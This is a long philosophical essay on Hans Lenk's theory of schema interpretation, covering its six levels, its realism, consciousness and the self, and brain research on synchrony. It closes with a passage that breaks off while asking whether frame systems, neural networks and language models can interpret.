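# Hans Lenk's theory of schema interpretation and what it implies for minds and machines

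## Schemata, the six levels of interpretation, and Lenk's realism

Methodological interpretationism is a theory of knowledge and action that the German philosopher Hans Lenk developed from the late 1970s onwards. Its central claim is that people perceive, think and act only by means of schemata. A schema is a general, reusable pattern that a person or other organism stores and uses to order what it perceives, thinks or does. Lenk called forming, activating and reactivating such patterns "schema interpretation", which covers much more than reading texts. He used the term "interpretive construct" (*Interpretationskonstrukt*) for anything people can grasp or describe only in this way, such as a motive or the self. The word "methodological" means that the theory is only a model of how grasping works, not a doctrine of what exists.

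Lenk (1935–2024) studied philosophy and mathematics at Freiburg and Kiel, and later cybernetics in Berlin. He won an Olympic gold medal in 1960 with the German rowing eight. He held a chair of philosophy at Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003. He set out the theory mainly in *Interpretationskonstrukte* (1993) and *Schemaspiele* ("Schema Games", 1995). *Kleine Philosophie des Gehirns* ("A Short Philosophy of the Brain", 2001) and *Bewusstsein als Schemainterpretation* ("Consciousness as Schema Interpretation", 2004) apply it to the brain and to consciousness. In *Philosophie und Interpretation*, Lenk hoped that the theory would bridge the gap in method between the natural sciences and the humanities.

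### From Kant's schematism to Rumelhart's schemata

The term "schema" comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he asked how a general concept can apply to the particular things we sense. He answered that a rule for producing images, which he called a schema, connects the concept to the image. An image alone is not enough, because any image of a triangle shows one triangle, with angles of definite sizes, while the concept covers all triangles. In *Towards a Methodological Scheme-Interpretation*, Lenk (2018) quotes Kant's definition of a schema as a general procedure of the imagination "to render an image for a concept".

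Lenk kept the idea of an active procedure but dropped Kant's claim that the basic forms of understanding are the same for every rational being. In *Lebensformen in Schemaspielen*, Lenk (2014) allows far more variation and thinks that other knowing beings might have entirely different forms.

Lenk turned to psychology for the details, especially to a 1978 report by the American cognitive psychologist David Rumelhart, who called schemata "the building blocks of cognition". As Lenk describes Rumelhart's view, a schema has variables, much as a play has parts for actors to fill, and it belongs to a network of wider and narrower schemata.

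The worked example is the schema SELLING. It has variables for a seller, a buyer, the goods and a medium of exchange, normally money. It includes a subschema of bargaining, with offers, acceptances and refusals, which carries expectations about how sellers and buyers behave. SELLING falls under the more general schema EXCHANGE. BUYING is on the same level as SELLING, and nobody can understand it without SELLING, since each defines the other. Hearing the word "sell" activates the whole cluster more or less automatically. The schema is a product of culture. Lenk remarks that a people with no contact with a money economy may lack it and still have a schema for bartering goods.

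Instantiating a schema means binding its variables to the features of one situation. Suppose Anna sells her old bicycle to Ben. Anna is the seller, Ben is the buyer, and the bicycle is the goods. The price is eighty euros, which they settle on after Ben offers sixty. An onlooker sees only a bicycle and some banknotes change hands. The schema lets the onlooker infer that the bicycle now belongs to Ben and that Anna has no claim to get it back. The variables also have constraints. If Ben gives nothing in return for the bicycle, SELLING does not fit, and the onlooker has to try GIVING or LENDING.

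Lenk compares this with scientific explanation, where a general law and a description of a single case together yield a conclusion. He adds that the likeness is partial, because fitting a schema to a case is seldom a strict deduction from a universal law.

Rumelhart equated our schemata with our knowledge. Lenk found this too narrow and included skills, norms and plans. He also described schemata more as procedures than as static structures. He took from another psychologist, Ulric Neisser, the view that forming a schema is already interpretation, and that an organism looks for information rather than waiting for it.

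Lenk concedes that "schema", the basic concept of his theory, has no explicit definition that is free of circularity. Words such as "pattern", "frame", "script" and "construct" mean roughly the same thing. Psychologists therefore explain the concept by using it, as Rumelhart does when he states the features that schemata have within his theory. Lenk also leaves open whether a schema is a piece of stored data or a structure that processes data.

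A term can reasonably be defined through its role in a theory, as "point" is in geometry, but the axioms of geometry are exact enough to rule things out. The listed features of schemata are so loose that almost any regularity in how an organism responds will count as one. This is a problem for Lenk's claim that *all* grasping uses schemata, because a critic has no independent way to show that a schema is absent.

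### The six levels

Lenk makes the concept more concrete with a scale that ranks schemata by how far people can change them. He published the scale in 1993 and later divided the third level in two. "IS" stands for *Interpretationsstufe* (level of interpretation).

- IS1 is primary interpretation, which biology fixes. Anyone with normal sight who faces a contrast of light and dark has to see it. Reflexes belong here too.
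- IS2 covers patterns that habit forms before language comes in, such as taking two colours or two shapes to be alike. Inheritance supplies the equipment, and learning does part of the work.
- IS3 covers conventions that a community hands down. IS3a holds those that need no words, for example a gesture of greeting. IS3b holds those in language or in something like it, including musical notation and mathematical formulas. Lenk borrows an example from Bernd-Michael Scherer, who wrote on Charles Peirce's theory of signs: people learn to recognise swimming as a kind of action, and after that the word alone calls up the idea.
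- IS4 is conscious classification. A zoologist places whales among the mammals. Anna enters her transaction in her accounts as a sale.
- IS5 is explanation and justification. Anna gives her reasons for parting with the bicycle. Lenk counts such everyday reasoning here along with scientific theory.
- IS6 is meta-interpretation, the interpreting of one's own interpretations. Asking whether six levels are the right number is an instance. The level has no ceiling, since every meta-interpretation can become the object of another.

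Lenk says in general terms that above IS1 the alternatives become more variable and more open to conscious choice. Applied to each level, this suggests roughly the following. At IS1, people cannot change the schema at will and can only work around it. Humans cannot sense ultrasound as bats do, for example, but they can build instruments that detect it and read the results with their ordinary eyesight. At IS2, retraining can change a habit, slowly and mostly without awareness. At IS3, conventions do change, but hardly ever because one person wants them to. At IS4, a single person can decide to sort things differently, and at IS5 they can replace one explanation with another. At IS6, people can question the whole way of sorting and explaining.

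Lenk ranks schemata by how changeable they are and also by how conscious and abstract they are, but the two rankings can disagree. A prejudice about foreigners is a classification with reasons attached, which puts it at IS4 and IS5, yet it may last a lifetime. The habit of hearing two foreign vowels as the same sound is at IS2 and can weaken with practice.

### The basic principle

Lenk's basic axiom of methodological interpretationism is that all grasping, cognition and action depend on interpretation, because they rest on the activation of schemata. He argues for this in the essays of 2014 and 2018.

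1. To grasp something is to grasp it *as* something: to set it off from other things and bring it under a form, a similarity or a concept.
2. A form or concept is general. It reaches beyond any single experience, so the single experience cannot supply it. It must already be there, by inheritance or learning, or the organism must form it on the spot.
3. Such general patterns are schemata, and to bring a case under one is to activate it.
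4. Action has the same structure, since people act under goals, norms and routines, or at the least from drives that follow a pattern.
5. To interpret, in the wide sense, is to form, activate and apply schemata.
6. Therefore all grasping and all action depend on interpretation.

Step 5 is a definition, and step 3 is close to one, so the argument depends mainly on the first two. Step 2 is plausible, and the biology of the senses supports it, since what an animal can pick out depends on its organs and dispositions. Step 1 is easier to dispute. Someone startled by a loud bang has registered something before taking it for a gunshot or a slammed door. Lenk holds that even processes below the threshold of attention aim at a schematised grasp, and he could say that the startle response already picks the bang out from the background noise. That reply works if every selective response counts as grasping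 something "as" something. But then a plant that turns towards the window grasps the light as light, and "as" no longer means much.

The American pragmatist Richard Shusterman makes a related complaint about the word "interpretation" in his essay *Beneath Interpretation* (1990), though he was criticizing universal claims of this kind, not Lenk in particular. Someone who hears a plain request in their own language usually just understands it and acts. Shusterman argues that interpretation begins when we have trouble understanding, and that the word gets its meaning from this contrast. He grants that immediate understanding is selective, fallible and dependent on background, but denies that this makes it interpretation.

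Lenk's defence is that he chose the label "schema interpretation" to keep his subject apart from the interpretation of texts, and that the brain's "constructing" is mostly unconscious and quite unlike an architect's. The levels also restore the contrast that Shusterman finds missing, because an involuntary perception at IS1 differs in kind from an argument at IS5.

This answers the charge of confusion but leaves the principle with little content. At the lowest level, "seeing light and dark is interpretation" means only that inherited dispositions structure perception, which no physiologist would deny. The informative parts of the theory are the scale and the claims about how its levels interact, and the universal principle adds little to them.

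Lenk's theory also seems to lead to an infinite regress: if an interpretation fixes what I grasp, another must fix that interpretation, and so on. Lenk agrees that there is no foundation free of interpretation and no "fact" that could settle the matter from outside. He replies that we can sort interpretations by level instead of piling them up indefinitely, and that in practice people stop the series at a point their community accepts.

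Lenk takes the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that justifications run out where the spade turns on hard rock. Lenk thinks this picture is misleading because the ground is only rather hard soil, which people can dig over by changing their customs.

Sorting the interpretations does not stop the regress, though, and communal agreement explains why people stop asking for further interpretations without showing that they are right to stop. Wittgenstein concluded from the same regress that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation and that shows itself in what people do. Lenk keeps the role of practice but still calls the stopping point interpretation. A better defence would be that the regress arises only if each activation of a schema requires an earlier act of interpreting, which does not happen at IS1. The eye applies the contrast of light and dark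 without a further schema for how to apply it. This defence removes the regress and brings Lenk very close to what Wittgenstein and Shusterman say in other words.

### Idealism, impregnation and the real world

In *Kritik der Hermeneutik* (2007), the philosopher Hans Krämer charges that if people reach everything through interpretation, as Lenk holds, nothing remains but interpretations. He names Lenk, along with Günter Abel, the other leading figure of German interpretation philosophy, and Hans-Georg Gadamer. As Angehrn (2008) explains in *Interpretation und Weltbezug*, a review of the book, Krämer argues that in both interpretation philosophy and Gadamer's hermeneutics, each reading follows on from earlier readings and never refers to anything originally uninterpreted, so one reading is in the end as good as another. Krämer wants to restore the ordinary idea that interpretations can come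 closer to their object or move further from it.

Lenk had long rejected the conclusion. The subtitle of *Erfassung der Wirklichkeit* (Lenk 2000) describes his theory of knowledge as "interpretation-realist", and he supports this realism mainly with the concept of impregnation. In direct perception, factors in the world act on the perceiver, whose schemata only mark them off and give them a shape. Lenk calls such interpretation impregnated because the world helps form it. He distinguishes it from mere products of interpretation, such as the entities that social rules create. For example, Ben's bicycle resists his hand whatever he thinks about it, while his ownership of it exists because people treat him as the owner. Lenk adds that this distinction, like all distinctions, is itself drawn within interpretation.

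The idea of impregnation rests on an argument about existence. Lenk (2022) develops it in *Was Kant a Methodological Interpretationist?*, drawing on Wolfgang Röd, a historian of philosophy who found a "rudimentary" realism in Kant. To speak of interpreting at all, one has to presuppose something that gets interpreted. Nobody can know this something apart from interpretation, so "reality in itself" works only as a limiting concept. The form in which people recognise objects depends on interpretation, but the existence of objects does not.

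Röd then attributed certain general structures to reality in itself. Lenk objects that this projects human ordering onto a reality that was supposed to lie beyond it. He prefers practical reasons for realism. People meet resistance when they act, and getting a bump from running into a wall is usually a hint that the world does not depend on them. He calls this position pragmatic realism.

The two lines of argument do not fit together easily. In 2022 Lenk follows Röd in denying that reality in itself causes appearances, since the concept of a cause applies only to objects that people have already interpreted. But the wall, the head and the bump are interpreted objects too, so the collision supports ordinary realism about walls but gives no direct evidence of a reality behind them. Impregnation raises a similar problem, because Lenk wrote in 2018 that "real" structures of the world have an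 impact on our actions and our means of representation, which seems to treat those structures as causes.

Lenk can reply that all such talk belongs to a model at IS6, and in *A scheme-interpretationist and actionistic scientific realism* he does distinguish what one accepts as ontologically basic from what is only a matter of method. This reply is consistent, but it means that impregnation cannot prove realism to someone who doubts it, because the concept assumes a world that does the impregnating. Krämer's charge in its plain form still fails, because Lenk says that there is one world, that interpretations of it can fail, and that it constrains some of them much more tightly than others.

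Abel's position is more open to objection. He distinguishes three levels of interpretation where Lenk has six: forming objects in experience, patterns formed by habit, and deliberate interpretation such as describing and explaining. These correspond roughly to IS1, to IS2 and IS3, and to IS4 to IS6. Abel wrote in 1989 that when interpretation changes at the deepest level, the world itself becomes a different world, because that level determines what can count as existing. He thought a scientific theory can still fail when applied to the world, but that the failure teaches us about our own deepest interpretations and not about the nature of things in themselves. Lenk, by contrast, presupposes a single world that people interpret in different ways.

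Lenk and Abel had debated their positions in the *Allgemeine Zeitschrift für Philosophie*, where Abel answered Lenk with *Interpretationsphilosophie* (1988). Ferdinand Fellmann responded to the exchange in the same journal with *Interpretationismus und symbolischer Pragmatismus* (1990).

Hilary Putnam's internal realism is the closest position to Lenk's in English-language philosophy. Putnam held that the question of what objects the world consists of makes sense only within a theory or description. Lenk agrees that we have no view of the world from outside every description. But he also accepts Röd's criticism that Putnam's position is incomplete, because at least a minimal external realism is unavoidable. Lenk notes that Putnam later moved to a pragmatic realism.

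Lenk agrees with the philosopher of science Ronald Giere that a model can at best fit some aspects of the world well, and never perfectly. *Methodological perspectivism and scheme-interpretationism in science and elsewhere* (Lenk, 2016) extends this view to everyday knowledge, and Lenk calls the result an "indirect" realism.

### Applying the theory to itself

If all grasping is interpretation, the basic principle is an interpretation too, which raises the question of why anyone should accept it. Lenk readily agrees that his theory is itself an interpretive construct, at IS6, with the same structure it ascribes to every other construct. He sees no contradiction or vicious circle in this. In 2018 he even counted the theory's application to itself as an advantage over Karl Popper's critical rationalism, which requires every scientific theory to specify the conditions that would refute it but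 specifies none for itself.

According to Angehrn, Krämer objects that a radical interpretationist contradicts himself by asserting his thesis, because he presents it as a straightforward account of how knowledge works. Krämer argues that we cannot know that we are interpreting unless we know what we are interpreting.

The force of this objection depends on which of Lenk's texts one reads. In 2014 he calls the principle a hypothesis within a methodological model, and someone can put forward a hypothesis about all human grasping, his own included, without contradiction. But in 2018 he says the indispensability of schema interpretation is "beyond any doubt and discussion", and that certainty is unjustified for a theory that counts itself among revisable interpretations. Applying the theory to itself shows that the principle is coherent but does not support it, since a rival account of knowledge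 might be coherent too. The comparison with Popper also helps Lenk less than he thinks, because he does not say what would refute his principle, and without a definition of "schema" it is hard to see what could.

Angehrn also has doubts about Krämer, but for a different reason. He defends the hermeneutic tradition more than he defends Lenk, but his point applies to Lenk's theory too. Krämer requires the object to exist before anyone interprets it. This requirement is too strong for institutions, customs and works of art, because people's understanding of them is part of what they are. Lenk says the same of social reality in general. For example, the bicycle existed before anyone thought of selling it, but there was no sale until Anna and Ben took what they were doing to be a sale.

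## Consciousness, the self and the brain

Lenk thought that the self has a standing similar to that of a sale, which exists only because people take it to be one. His essays of 2014 and 2018 contain the main steps of his argument about consciousness. In the 2014 essay, he refers readers to *Bewusstsein als Schemainterpretation* (2004) for the part about inner experience.

1. To perceive something consciously is to represent it, and to represent it a person must be mentally flexible enough to think of alternatives.
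2. To represent an object is to refer to it, and referring is itself an interpretive procedure.
3. This applies to the inner world even more than to the outer. People grasp their own experiences only so far as they form representations of them or already have schemata for them.
4. Experience has some constancy because people recognise things when they return, and to recognise something is to reactivate a schema.
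5. Schemata therefore shape whatever a person is conscious of.

The argument works well for someone with a toothache, because feeling the pain in a particular tooth, recognising it from yesterday and fearing an abscess all require general patterns. Step 1 is less secure. A newborn with colic seems to be in pain without having any alternatives in mind. If conscious perception requires mental flexibility, either the baby feels nothing or it is more flexible than we have reason to think.

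### What "consciousness as schema interpretation" means

The phrase could simply mean that schemata structure the contents of consciousness, as step 5 states. Lenk clearly holds this. It could also mean that our concept of consciousness is an interpretive construct. Lenk is committed to that as well, since his principle covers every concept people use to describe themselves. In 2018 he made the point about the division between "world" and "self", which he called an interpretational model when judged from the higher levels of his scale.

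Lenk does not hold the much stronger view that consciousness is nothing more than the activation of schemata. In 2014 he wrote that meaning and reference are additional to the neural processes, and his distinction between what is ontologically basic and what is only a matter of method also suggests that he does not hold this view.

Lenk's own theory also rules out the stronger claim. Much schema activation is unconscious, so activating a schema cannot be enough to make anything conscious. Lenk would need a further condition to distinguish conscious activations from unconscious ones, and his six levels do not provide it. A toothache, for example, is fully conscious even though it belongs near the bottom of the scale, since nobody chooses it.

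Lenk's account of schemata does not explain why a toothache hurts. He describes schemata as patterns that go beyond the "individual phenomenality" of a single experience, which lets the sufferer compare today's pain with yesterday's. But because they go beyond the single experience, they cannot account for how it feels.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by arguing that felt quality is only a misleading way of describing ourselves. Lenk's realism makes this argument hard for him to accept, because he holds that interpretation determines the form in which we grasp things, not whether they exist. He rejects the "myth" that anything is given to us free of interpretation, but this is compatible with pain being real. Perhaps nobody can grasp a pain without schemata, even though the schemata do not produce the hurting, which would then remain unexplained.

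Lenk also denies that inner life is wholly private. Wittgenstein had argued that nobody can follow a rule purely privately, since there would be no difference between following it and seeming to follow it. Lenk says the same of schemata. He calls their practised use "schema games", after Wittgenstein's language games. He regards some, though not all, as language games that people have learned to play inwardly. Silent counting would be an example.

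Lenk thinks that brain imaging now offers a further check on inner activity such as silent counting, because it gives outsiders access to the neural correlates. But researchers can find out which brain activity goes with silent counting only by asking people to count silently and trusting that they do, so the check still depends on the social criteria that Lenk hoped it would supplement.

### The subject as an "Agentur"

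Lenk regards the subject, which philosophers traditionally credited with structuring experience, as itself a higher-order interpretive construct. He calls it an abstract *Agentur* (an agency, in the sense of a bureau), not an *Agent*. An employment agency can turn down an application, although no extra person called "the agency" works alongside the staff. Similarly, "I recognised him" can be true without a little recogniser inside. Lenk writes that the organism, especially the cerebral cortex, actually does the structuring, and he puts the subject's "seeing" and "interpreting" in quotation marks.

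The construct has practical uses. Lenk cites the American psychologist George Kelly, who saw people as everyday researchers with hypotheses about themselves and others. They use these hypotheses to make sense of what they have done and to plan and control what they do next. For example, someone who believes he is hopeless with money leaves the haggling to his wife, so he never gets better at it.

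The obvious objection to calling the self a construct is that a construct needs someone to construct it. If the self does the constructing, it must exist before it has constructed itself. If another self does it, the same question arises about that self. Lenk's answer is that the organism does the constructing, which stops the regress. A baby tells light from dark long before it has any notion of itself, so the structuring can start without a self and produce one later.

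Lenk treats the cortex as what really acts and the subject as an abstraction, but by his own principle people can describe both only as constructs formed through schemata. His realism allows him to say that the cortex exists however we conceive of it, but it would equally allow him to say this of the subject. To justify the distinction, he needs to show that the world constrains our idea of a cortex more tightly than our idea of a self. This is plausible, since a surgeon can touch a cortex, but Lenk does not argue for it.

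In *Kein neues Menschenbild* ("No New Image of Man"), the philosopher Peter Janich (2009) raises a related objection to naturalistic brain research. He argues that a science contradicts itself if it denies the existence of the subjects who carry it out. Lenk avoids this contradiction because calling something a construct does not deny that it exists. For example, Ben's ownership of the bicycle is a construct, but the police can still arrest someone for stealing it.

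The objection does count against the remark about the cortex, though. Lenk's theory is a piece of meta-interpretation, which requires someone to weigh arguments and correct mistakes, and a cortex does not do that by itself. The human being, whom Lenk calls "the meta-interpreting being" in the same essay, is a better candidate. On this reading, the whole person does the constructing, and the inner subject is one of the ways this person describes himself. This fits well with Lenk's version of Descartes's "I think", which is *interpretando cogito, ago* ("by interpreting I think, I act").

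### Neuronal assemblies and the 40 hertz rhythm

Lenk looked for the physical basis of schemata in the brain research of the 1980s and early 1990s. That research built on a learning rule proposed by the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. Under this rule, the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. Cells that are often active together come to form a neuronal assembly, in which a signal to some of the cells can activate the rest. This would explain why someone who glimpses a saddle and one wheel behind a hedge sees a bicycle.

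Assemblies are hard to tell apart when several are active at once. Suppose a red ball lies next to a green cube. The cells for red, green, round and cubic all fire, and a list of active cells does not show which colour goes with which shape. Christoph von der Malsburg, a German brain theorist, proposed that cells representing the same object fire in synchrony, so their timing shows which features go together. This would let one cell join different assemblies from moment to moment.

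The neurophysiologist Wolf Singer and his colleagues found a rhythm that could do this job, at around 40 hertz, or one cycle every 25 milliseconds. The cells for "red" and "round" might peak together at the start of each cycle, and those for "green" and "cubic" ten milliseconds later. As Lenk describes the hypothesis, overlapping groups of cells adapt to the basic rhythm and settle into a common phase, which stabilises the pattern. In his view, forming an assembly underlies learning a schema, and reactivating the assembly underlies applying the schema.

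The biologist Gerhard Roth added the idea that the brain is an interpreting system. Nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are much alike, so the brain has to give them meaning, partly according to where they arrive. Singer spoke of "brain constructs". This vocabulary was so close to Lenk's that in 2018 he thought neuroscience was "on the brink" of a naturalised theory of schemata. But the brain research he cites for this dates from 1986 to 1994, and later evidence is much less favourable.

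In the best-known early study, published in *Nature* in 1989, Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Singer reported that cells in separate parts of the cat visual cortex synchronised strongly when one long bar moved across the field of view. The synchrony was weaker when two short bars moved in the same direction, and absent when they moved in opposite directions. The hypothesis predicts this, since the long bar is one object.

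Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner got a different result with monkeys in *Neuronal synchrony does not correlate with motion coherence in cortical area MT* (2003). They showed the monkeys overlapping gratings that look like either one moving surface or two surfaces sliding over each other. Cells in a cortical motion area did not synchronise more when the gratings looked like one surface. Synchrony therefore cannot be the brain's general way of grouping features.

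The link with consciousness has also lost support. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that oscillations near 40 hertz underlie visual awareness. In the 2016 review *Neural correlates of consciousness*, Koch and three colleagues no longer considered activity in this frequency range a reliable marker of consciousness.

The Cogitate Consortium also measured synchrony in a large test of two rival theories, published in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it through the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts constrain one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters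 of both theories agreed on the design and predictions in advance.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging and 102 with magnetoencephalography, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of the other 34, who were patients. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised while the image was visible, but they did not. Workspace theory predicted a new burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The team did find synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people saw.

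The experiment does not support the idea that a lasting common rhythm holds a conscious content together, though it did not test Singer's hypothesis directly. All the images were also easy to see, so the team could not compare seeing an image with missing it. Some of the signals may therefore come from visual processing that would occur without awareness.

Lenk's theory depends little on the 40 hertz hypothesis. It requires some process by which a pattern can form, last and start up again, and Hebb's strengthened connections could provide this without any rhythm. Almost any theory of memory requires such a process, so brain research does not confirm Lenk's theory in particular. Lenk is less convincing when he writes that there are coherent oscillations in social life too, as people adjust their schemata to one another. He leaves open whether this is an analogy or a true generalisation, and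 it is hard to see how it could be more than an analogy.

### The semantic gap

Even if researchers knew exactly which cells fire when an onlooker recognises a sale, they would still not know why that firing is *about* a sale. Lenk calls this the semantic gap and considers it the central question of the modern mind-body problem. *Einsichten und Eingriffe in das Gehirn* ("Insights into and Interventions in the Brain"), a 2008 study for the German parliament by Hennen, Grünwald and colleagues, found that researchers' knowledge was weakest at the same point. They had learned a great deal about single cells and large functional systems, but understood much less about the networks in between, where stimuli turn into meaningful contents.

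The American philosopher Ruth Millikan made one of the most detailed attempts to close the gap in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She explains meaning by function, and explains function by history. Hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier hearts get passed on. In the same way, a state in a frog's brain means that there is food because such states helped earlier frogs when there was food. This allows for error. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, because its brain state still means that there is food, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping.

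Lenk calls the theory well elaborated but says that even it does not fully bridge the gap. He gives no reason, but one may be that evolutionary history leaves the meaning of a brain state open. For the frog's ancestors, food, flies and small dark moving things nearly always occurred together, so the frog's brain state could mean any of them. Millikan can reply that only the food benefited the frogs.

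Another possible reason is that SELLING is too recent for natural selection to have shaped it. She answers that learning and copied conventions also give things functions. This is close to Lenk's view that schemata depend on a community, so he dismisses her too quickly. If the gap remains, he needs to explain what a history of use leaves out.

Lenk hoped that imaging brain activity in real time might one day help to bridge the gap between neural and mental processes, or at least show how they run in parallel. He admitted that most of this was *Zukunftsmusik*, a dream of the future. For now, imaging shows only correlates. One of his examples comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that even a mathematician's most abstract thoughts involve emotion. Scans can show that areas involved in emotion are active during such thinking, but they do not show what the thought is about.

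Lenk's caution is right for imaging, but brain researchers have stronger methods. Hennen and colleagues discuss electrodes that doctors implant to treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders, and warn that such devices could affect a patient's behaviour and personality. If stimulating the brain changes the person, the connection is causal and not just a correlation, though it still does not explain meaning.

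Lenk's principle also applies to the language of brain research. A neuroscientist who writes that the brain "interprets" a signal or "decides" to move a hand is applying a schema. The schema DECIDING has variables for a decider, options and reasons, and brain tissue fills few of them. Lenk's theory supports the view that such a sentence expresses a model, which may be useful, although no scan shows a brain deciding. The same is true of his own statement that the cortex does the structuring. Some followers of Wittgenstein go further and conclude that such sentences are nonsense, because only a whole person can decide anything.

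### The German dispute over free will

This question of language became public in Germany in the 2000s, when several leading brain researchers declared free will an illusion. A sceptical article in the University of Frankfurt's research magazine, Forschung Frankfurt (2005), printed some of their slogans, including one from Singer that our wiring determines us and that we should stop talking about freedom. Singer and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin both spoke at a debate in Berlin on 2 July 2004, which appeared in print as the Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften's *Zur Freiheit des Willens II* (2006).

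Singer was more careful about method, conceding in *Selbsterfahrung und neurobiologische Fremdbeschreibung* that the brain has to use its own cognitive tools to understand itself and that nobody knows whether this can succeed. Lenk accepted the same circularity in his own theory and did not consider it a defect.

Hennen and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the claims about free will. To undermine the idea of guilt in criminal law, researchers would have to reconstruct the state of the offender's brain just before the crime and show that it fully determined the decision. They were far from being able to do this, so Hennen and colleagues saw no reason for now to revise ordinary ideas of guilt and responsibility.

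Lenk's influence on the dispute over free will is visible in a Karlsruhe dissertation by the physicist Elmar Sauter, who thanks him for correcting many naive physical assumptions. *Willensfreiheit und deterministisches Chaos* (Sauter, 2013) reviews the best-known brain experiments on free will and then devotes a chapter, with twelve theses, to Lenk's approach. Sauter asks what people can sensibly mean by free will, not whether it exists, and Lenk treats most such questions the same way.

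Lenk's view of the self weakens the most dramatic of the researchers' claims, that our brains decide and we do not. That claim assumes that a decision can be made by us or by our brains, but not by both. Finding only nerve cells would be a problem if the self were an inner agent, but if it is an *Agentur*, we should not expect to find it among the cells, just as we would not expect to find an employment agency among its own staff. This argument supports only the way people talk about themselves. It does not show that anyone could have chosen differently, and a determinist can accept all of it.

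## Whether a machine can interpret

The schema concept that Lenk adopted from psychology comes partly from computing. In the 1970s, researchers who wanted programs to understand stories and pictures found that the programs lacked ordinary background knowledge. In 1974 the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed storing this knowledge in "frames", data structures that each represent a familiar kind of situation. A frame for a child's birthday party, for example, has slots for the guests, the presents and the cake. Slots have default values, so a program that reads about a party can assume there is a cake even if the text doesn't mention one.

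In 1977, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson added an order in time with their "scripts", which list the steps of a routine. The best-known script covers a restaurant visit: going in, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. If a program with this script reads that John ordered chicken and left a large tip, it can infer that he ate the chicken.

In 2018 Lenk asked whether frames, scripts and schemata are essentially one concept. He also called Rumelhart's comparison of schemata with computer programs "certainly fruitful". Schemata and programs both have variables, and both can include checks on how well they fit the data. In the SELLING schema, bargaining works much like a subroutine that a larger program calls.

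### Schemata without stored rules

Frames and scripts are rigid because somebody has to write down every slot in advance. A bedroom with a sofa fits neither the bedroom frame nor the living room frame. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and colleagues obtained more flexible schemata from a small neural network, a set of simple units that excite or inhibit one another.

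Each of the 40 units stood for something a room can have, such as an oven, a bed or a ceiling. The researchers asked people to imagine five kinds of room and to say which of the 40 features each room had. From the answers they calculated the strength, or weight, of the connection between any two units *i* and *j*:

weight = ln [ p(both) × p(neither) / ( p(only *i*) × p(only *j*) ) ]

The weight is positive if two features tend to occur together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Suppose 4 of 20 rooms have both an oven and a toaster, 13 have neither, 1 has only an oven and 2 have only a toaster. The weight is the natural logarithm of 26, or about 3.3, so an active oven unit strongly excites the toaster unit.

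To run the network, the researchers switched on one or two units and kept them on. The other units repeatedly adjusted to the signals reaching them until the pattern stopped changing. With "oven" on, the network settled into a typical kitchen. With "bed" and "sofa" on, it settled into a large, rather grand bedroom, although nobody had written a frame for one.

This network's knowledge of kitchens is held entirely in its weights, and the kitchen is one of the patterns they allow the network to settle into. Nothing in it is labelled KITCHEN, and no rule states that kitchens have ovens. Lenk leaves open whether a schema stores data or processes it, but that distinction does not apply to this kind of network, because the same weights do both.

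### Lenk on computers

Lenk's most direct remark on computers is in a footnote to his 2014 essay. He writes that a person recognises an object at once, whereas a usual program on a von Neumann computer, which carries out instructions one at a time, has to work through the object's features in turn. He thought only highly parallel processing could explain the brain's speed. He called the brain "still" superior to almost every computer at recognising patterns and considered parallel network models promising.

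In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who had also worked on the 1986 study, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a competition in recognising photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the next best entry. By early 2015 a team at Microsoft had reduced the error rate to below 5 per cent, slightly better than the usual estimate for humans.

So Lenk had backed the right kind of model. But his contrast between serial and parallel processing does not separate brains from computers in principle, because a serial computer can simulate a parallel network one step at a time, and parallel hardware only runs the network faster.

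Lenk's other writings on information technology are about responsibility. In *Können Informationssysteme moralisch verantwortlich sein?*, Lenk (1989) asked whether information systems can be morally responsible. In *Technological responsibility and the Humanities*, he listed the technocratic tendency of information systems, including threats to privacy, among the reasons the scope of human responsibility has grown. None of these remarks concerns language models, the neural networks that developers train to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

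### Schemata and meaning in language models

Lenk wrote his theory about living beings, but it implies four conditions for interpretation in the full sense. An interpreter has to activate schemata, and its states have to mean something. It has to take part in a community that can check whether it follows a schema correctly. Finally, it has to be able to interpret its own interpretations. Applying these conditions to language models goes beyond what Lenk wrote.

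Language models seem to activate schemata. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot". This looks very much like a schema with a variable for the word whose opposite is requested.

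Language models even have a counterpart to IS1, the level that biology fixes in human beings. Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into chunks, often whole words, and the model cannot change this. As a result, models have often miscounted the letters in a word. They can avoid this by writing a small program to count the letters, much as people build instruments to detect ultrasound. But Lenk defines a schema so loosely that this condition is easy to satisfy.

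Meaning is harder to judge. A program with a frame for SELLING has a slot called BUYER, but the word means something only to the programmers. A language model might likewise learn which words go with "bicycle" without having any connection to bicycles, though many current models also process images, run programs and respond to the results. Their training favours internal states that lead to correct answers or working code. This gives those states a function in Millikan's sense, which makes it possible for them to be mistaken.

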